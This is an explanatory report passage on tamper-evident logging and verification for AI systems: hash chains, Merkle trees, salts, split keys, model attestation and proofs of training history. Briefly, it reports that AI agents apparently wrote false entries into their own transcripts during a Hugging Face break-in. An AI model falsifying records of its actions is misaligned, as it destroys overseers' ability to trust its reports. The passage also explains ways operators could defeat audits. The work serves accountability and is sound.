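Here r_i is record number i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The first step uses an agreed starting value, h_0. *Mandato* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, uses essentially this formula.

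Suppose a developer's software writes 1,000 records on Monday. It joins the first record to h_0 and hashes the result to get h_1, then joins the second record to h_1 and hashes that to get h_2, and so on up to h_1000. At midnight the developer sends h_1000 to an outsider, such as a regulator or a timestamping service, which notes the date. The outsider receives 32 bytes and learns nothing about the records' contents. Tuesday's chain starts from h_1000.

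Three years later, an investigator obtains Monday's records and repeats the calculation. If someone has changed a word in record 500, h_500 and every later hash will differ, so the final value will not match the one the outsider kept. Removing record 500 also changes the final value, because the software then joins record 501 to h_499 instead of h_500. If the developer admits the loss and supplies the original h_500, the investigator can resume from there and reach the correct final value, which locates the loss between records 499 and 501. Serial numbers inside the records would also show how many are missing.

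The method depends on the outsider's copy. *AuditWeave* (2026) points out that whoever controls the storage can alter a record and recompute the whole chain so that it looks valid. They could also cut the chain off at record 900, since the first 900 records form a valid chain by themselves. Amazon's cloud service lets customers check their logs for changes, but *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that this check requires trusting Amazon, so it fails if Amazon is a party to the dispute.

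Daily lodging also gives someone several hours to rewrite a record before its hash leaves the building. Hourly lodging would shorten that time, and a year of hourly hashes takes up only about 280 kilobytes.

### Merkle trees

To check a chain, an investigator needs every record from that day, which may include thousands of strangers' conversations. A Merkle tree lets the developer prove that it logged one record without showing the others. Software hashes each record, then keeps pairing the hashes and hashing each pair until one hash, called the root, remains. The developer gives the root to an outsider. Transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains that changing any record changes every hash above it, including the root.

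To prove that a record belongs to the tree, the developer supplies the record and one neighbouring hash from each level. The investigator hashes the record, joins the result to its neighbour and hashes the pair, repeats this up the tree, and compares the final hash with the lodged root. Each level has half as many hashes as the one below, so doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof. A million is about 2^20, so a proof for a million records needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

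Web browsers already rely on Merkle trees in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. A log's operator can prove that today's tree still contains everything in yesterday's. The operator also issues signed timestamps for entries. According to the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft of the technical standard, anyone who has seen a timestamp can later demand proof that its entry is in the log, and failure to provide that proof is evidence that the operator did something wrong.

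An AI company could give its users similar receipts. *AEX* (2026) proposes a digital signature that ties each request to its reply, so a user could show that the company had handled a conversation even if the company could no longer produce it. Users would then hold a small part of the evidence independently of the company. A person harmed by someone else's agent would have no receipt unless the agent also left one with the websites it visited.

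Different outsiders also need to compare the roots they receive. Otherwise, a company could keep two versions of its log and show one to a regulator and the other to a court.

Tamper-evident logs need little computing power. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reported a system that could add more than 1,750 events a second. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) describes a system for small devices that handled more than 130,000 records a second. In a test with 100,000 records, it used less than five megabytes of memory.

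### Salts for guessable records

A hash is poor protection for a short or predictable record. If a memo contains only the words "release approved" or "release refused", an outsider can hash both phrases and see which one matches. A six-digit staff number has only a million possibilities, which an ordinary laptop can try in about a second.

The software should therefore add a salt, a string of random data, to each record before hashing it. With a 32-byte salt, an outsider who guesses the memo's exact wording would still have to find the right salt among 2^256 possibilities to confirm the guess. The developer stores the salt secretly with the record and reveals both to prove what the record said. Every record needs its own salt, because revealing a shared one would expose the other records to guessing. In a Merkle tree, one of the 20 hashes in a proof normally comes from a neighbouring record,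 so an unsalted tree could leak somebody else's information. If the developer loses a salt, it can no longer prove that the surviving record is genuine.

### Records that nobody logged or that were false from the start

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an action the software never logged leaves no gap in the chain. *Mandato* says that an auditor can verify a log's completeness without trusting the operator, but this can only mean verifying that nobody removed records after the system made them. The auditor would still find the chain intact if an agent had bypassed the logging software.

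A false record also passes every check if it was false when the software hashed it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues that commitments held outside OpenAI could have made it harder to rewrite the evidence of the Hugging Face break-in. That is true of entries the software had already recorded, but the agents seem to have put false entries into their transcripts as they went along, and a hash chain would have preserved those.

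Auditors can catch some omissions by comparing the log with a separate record. For example, a provider that charges by the amount of text sends bills, and its customers keep copies of them. If the bills cover ten million replies and the log contains nine million, the log is incomplete. Agents that a developer runs for its own research don't generate customer bills, but auditors might be able to use records of network traffic or computing time instead.

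A hash can reveal that a record is missing but cannot restore it. Like a colonial destruction certificate, it provides evidence that a document existed but does not preserve its contents.

### Sealed copies and destroyed keys

A developer can guard against loss by giving an independent custodian an encrypted copy of its records. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) similarly suggested that a public data trust receive an encrypted set of training checkpoints and use them to verify what data the developer had trained on.

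Deciding who should hold the encryption key is difficult. If only the developer has it, the developer can destroy it and make the custodian's copy useless, but if the custodian has it, a thief who breaks into the custodian's systems could read everything. Cryptographers can split a key into three shares so that any two will reconstruct it. The developer, the custodian and a court officer could hold one each. None of them could then open the file alone, but if one lost or destroyed a share, the other two could still open it.

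The developer might also deposit a file of meaningless data. An auditor could guard against this by having a few randomly chosen records opened and checking them against the deposited hashes. Storage is cheap for text but not for checkpoints. Keeping one two-terabyte checkpoint a day for a three-month training run would take about 180 terabytes.

Sealed copies make it harder to honour a user's request to delete a conversation, because someone would have to search every backup for it. If the developer encrypts each user's conversations with a separate key, it can have the key destroyed instead. Every copy, including the custodian's, then becomes unreadable at once. The hash chain still works if the software computed it from the encrypted text. Destroying the key protects the user only if nobody has copied it and the encryption remains secure.

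A company could use the same method to destroy evidence much faster than officials could burn files. *Vanish*, a 2009 paper by Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues, described self-destructing data designed partly to protect old emails from legal demands. Splitting the keys reduces the danger, because the developer would need another holder to destroy a share too. That holder could refuse during a lawsuit, and could record which keys were destroyed, when and why.

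### Proving which model produced a reply

Dehghantanha and Homayoun want version attestation that would tie each reply to an exact model and its settings. A developer can commit to the model by publishing a hash of its weights. To cover the settings, *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes that the attestation also include the serving code, the filters and the method for choosing each word.

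The simplest attestation is a signed receipt that names the model version. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that the receipt is only a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. The receipt would still stop a company from later claiming it used a different version. Some services do misidentify their models. *AEX* cites an audit of 17 unofficial services that claimed to be compatible with developers' official ones. Nearly 46 per cent of the connections tested failed a check of the model's identity.

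Another approach uses chips that can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement of which code is running there. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes how a developer could build a service this way. Customers then have to trust the chip maker instead of the AI company, and Song notes that the method does not cover Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips.

An outsider with a trusted copy of the model can also rerun the prompt and compare the outputs. The method in *DiFR* (2025) could distinguish a full model from a cheaper version with compressed weights almost perfectly after 300 tokens of output. This works for models that anyone can download, but customers of a closed model have no copy to run. Some related methods compare fingerprints of the model's internal calculations instead of its words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) warns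 that a dishonest provider could pass these checks by writing any text and computing matching fingerprints afterwards.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data, which avoids the need for a copy. In Song's system, the provider commits to its weights, hidden instructions and sampling rule, then proves that randomly chosen parts of the calculation behind a reply were correct. For a model with 0.6 billion weights, far smaller than the leading ones, one type of proof took about seven and a half minutes on a graphics processor.

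At its default setting, Song's system could accept a reply even if the provider had skipped almost half of the calculation. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the calculation would raise the number of parts to check from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the work of proving by about 6.6. A proof that passes at the default setting is good evidence that the provider did not replace the whole model, but weak evidence about smaller changes.

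*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a method that needs fewer resources. The provider publishes a hash of its model, stores about a kilobyte of data per token and submits to random audits. The provider may delete the data if the user does not request an audit by a deadline, so someone who discovered the harm months later could find the data gone, as with ordinary inference logs.

### Verifying a training history

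A developer may also say that it trained a model only on certain data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) considers how governments could check such a claim. Chips would occasionally save part of the weights they were using and record its hash. The developer would keep the full training record and give inspectors only hashes of it. Inspectors would later rerun short stretches of the training in a computing centre that both sides trusted, and check that each stretch led from one checkpoint to the next.

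Shavit left reliable detection of forged histories as an open problem. He suggested that companies could start by voluntarily publishing hashes of their training lineage, though this would not prove they had trained no other models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that the chip-based logging was one to five years away.

Rerunning every stretch would cost as much as the original training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, found a cheaper test. A model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on, so they measured

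M(d, W) = (average loss of W on held-back data) − (loss of W on d)

where W is a checkpoint, d is a piece of training text, and loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the developer really used d just before saving W, M should be unusually high at that checkpoint. They also derived the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. A developer that later swapped in a different dataset would get a different order, which would not fit the checkpoints.

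Choi and colleagues mainly tested a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, but also tested models with up to a billion. Checking 1 per cent of the training text added about 1.3 per cent to the computation needed for training. The method exposed histories that joined two separate training runs or included invented checkpoints. But it could miss a modest amount of secret data added in a few places, so they wrote that it could not yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. It also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, because nobody knows the training data in advance. This is a large gap because developers now use reinforcement learning heavily to train agents.

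In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) put a hash chain inside the training program. Each entry covers one training step and contains compact fingerprints of the weights before and after the step, along with a hash of the data used. The program also reruns a random 1 per cent of the steps. On models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights, it almost always detected secret additions and omissions large enough to poison a model. In the main tests on several processors, it increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent.

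Rerunning steps is less likely to catch small changes. A random check of 1 per cent of steps would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of 300 falsified steps (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95), but only a 1 per cent chance of including a single falsified step. The fast version of the system also assumes that the developer cannot take apart or imitate a disguised program running on the developer's own machines. A large company with skilled engineers would have a better chance than most of doing so.

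Other recent systems make different compromises. *ReplayAudit* (2026) chooses which training steps to rerun only after the developer has sealed its records, so the developer cannot prepare just those steps. The tested version lacked the planned public source of randomness and could not prove that the training text came from the agreed dataset. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reduces storage by saving the model's state only at intervals and recalculating the states in between. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets a developer prove how well a finished model performs on chosen text without revealing the weights or making the auditor repeat the calculation, but the proof does not show how the developer trained the model.

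### Use by AI developers

In 2023, *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* reported that developers typically did not use tools for verifying training data and made general claims that nobody could check. There is still no public evidence that a leading developer deposits hashes of its inference logs, agent transcripts or training lineage with an outside party, although some may do so privately. Anthropic's ledger of software flaws seems to be the only public example of a leading developer using hash commitments on a large scale, and it covers none of those records.

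*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that businesses using AI agents protect their logs and make tampering evident. They could do this now with hash chains and Merkle trees, which are decades old and cost little to run. Methods for verifying a training history are much less mature. The largest model Liu and Sharma tested had 2 billion weights, while some commercial models have a trillion.
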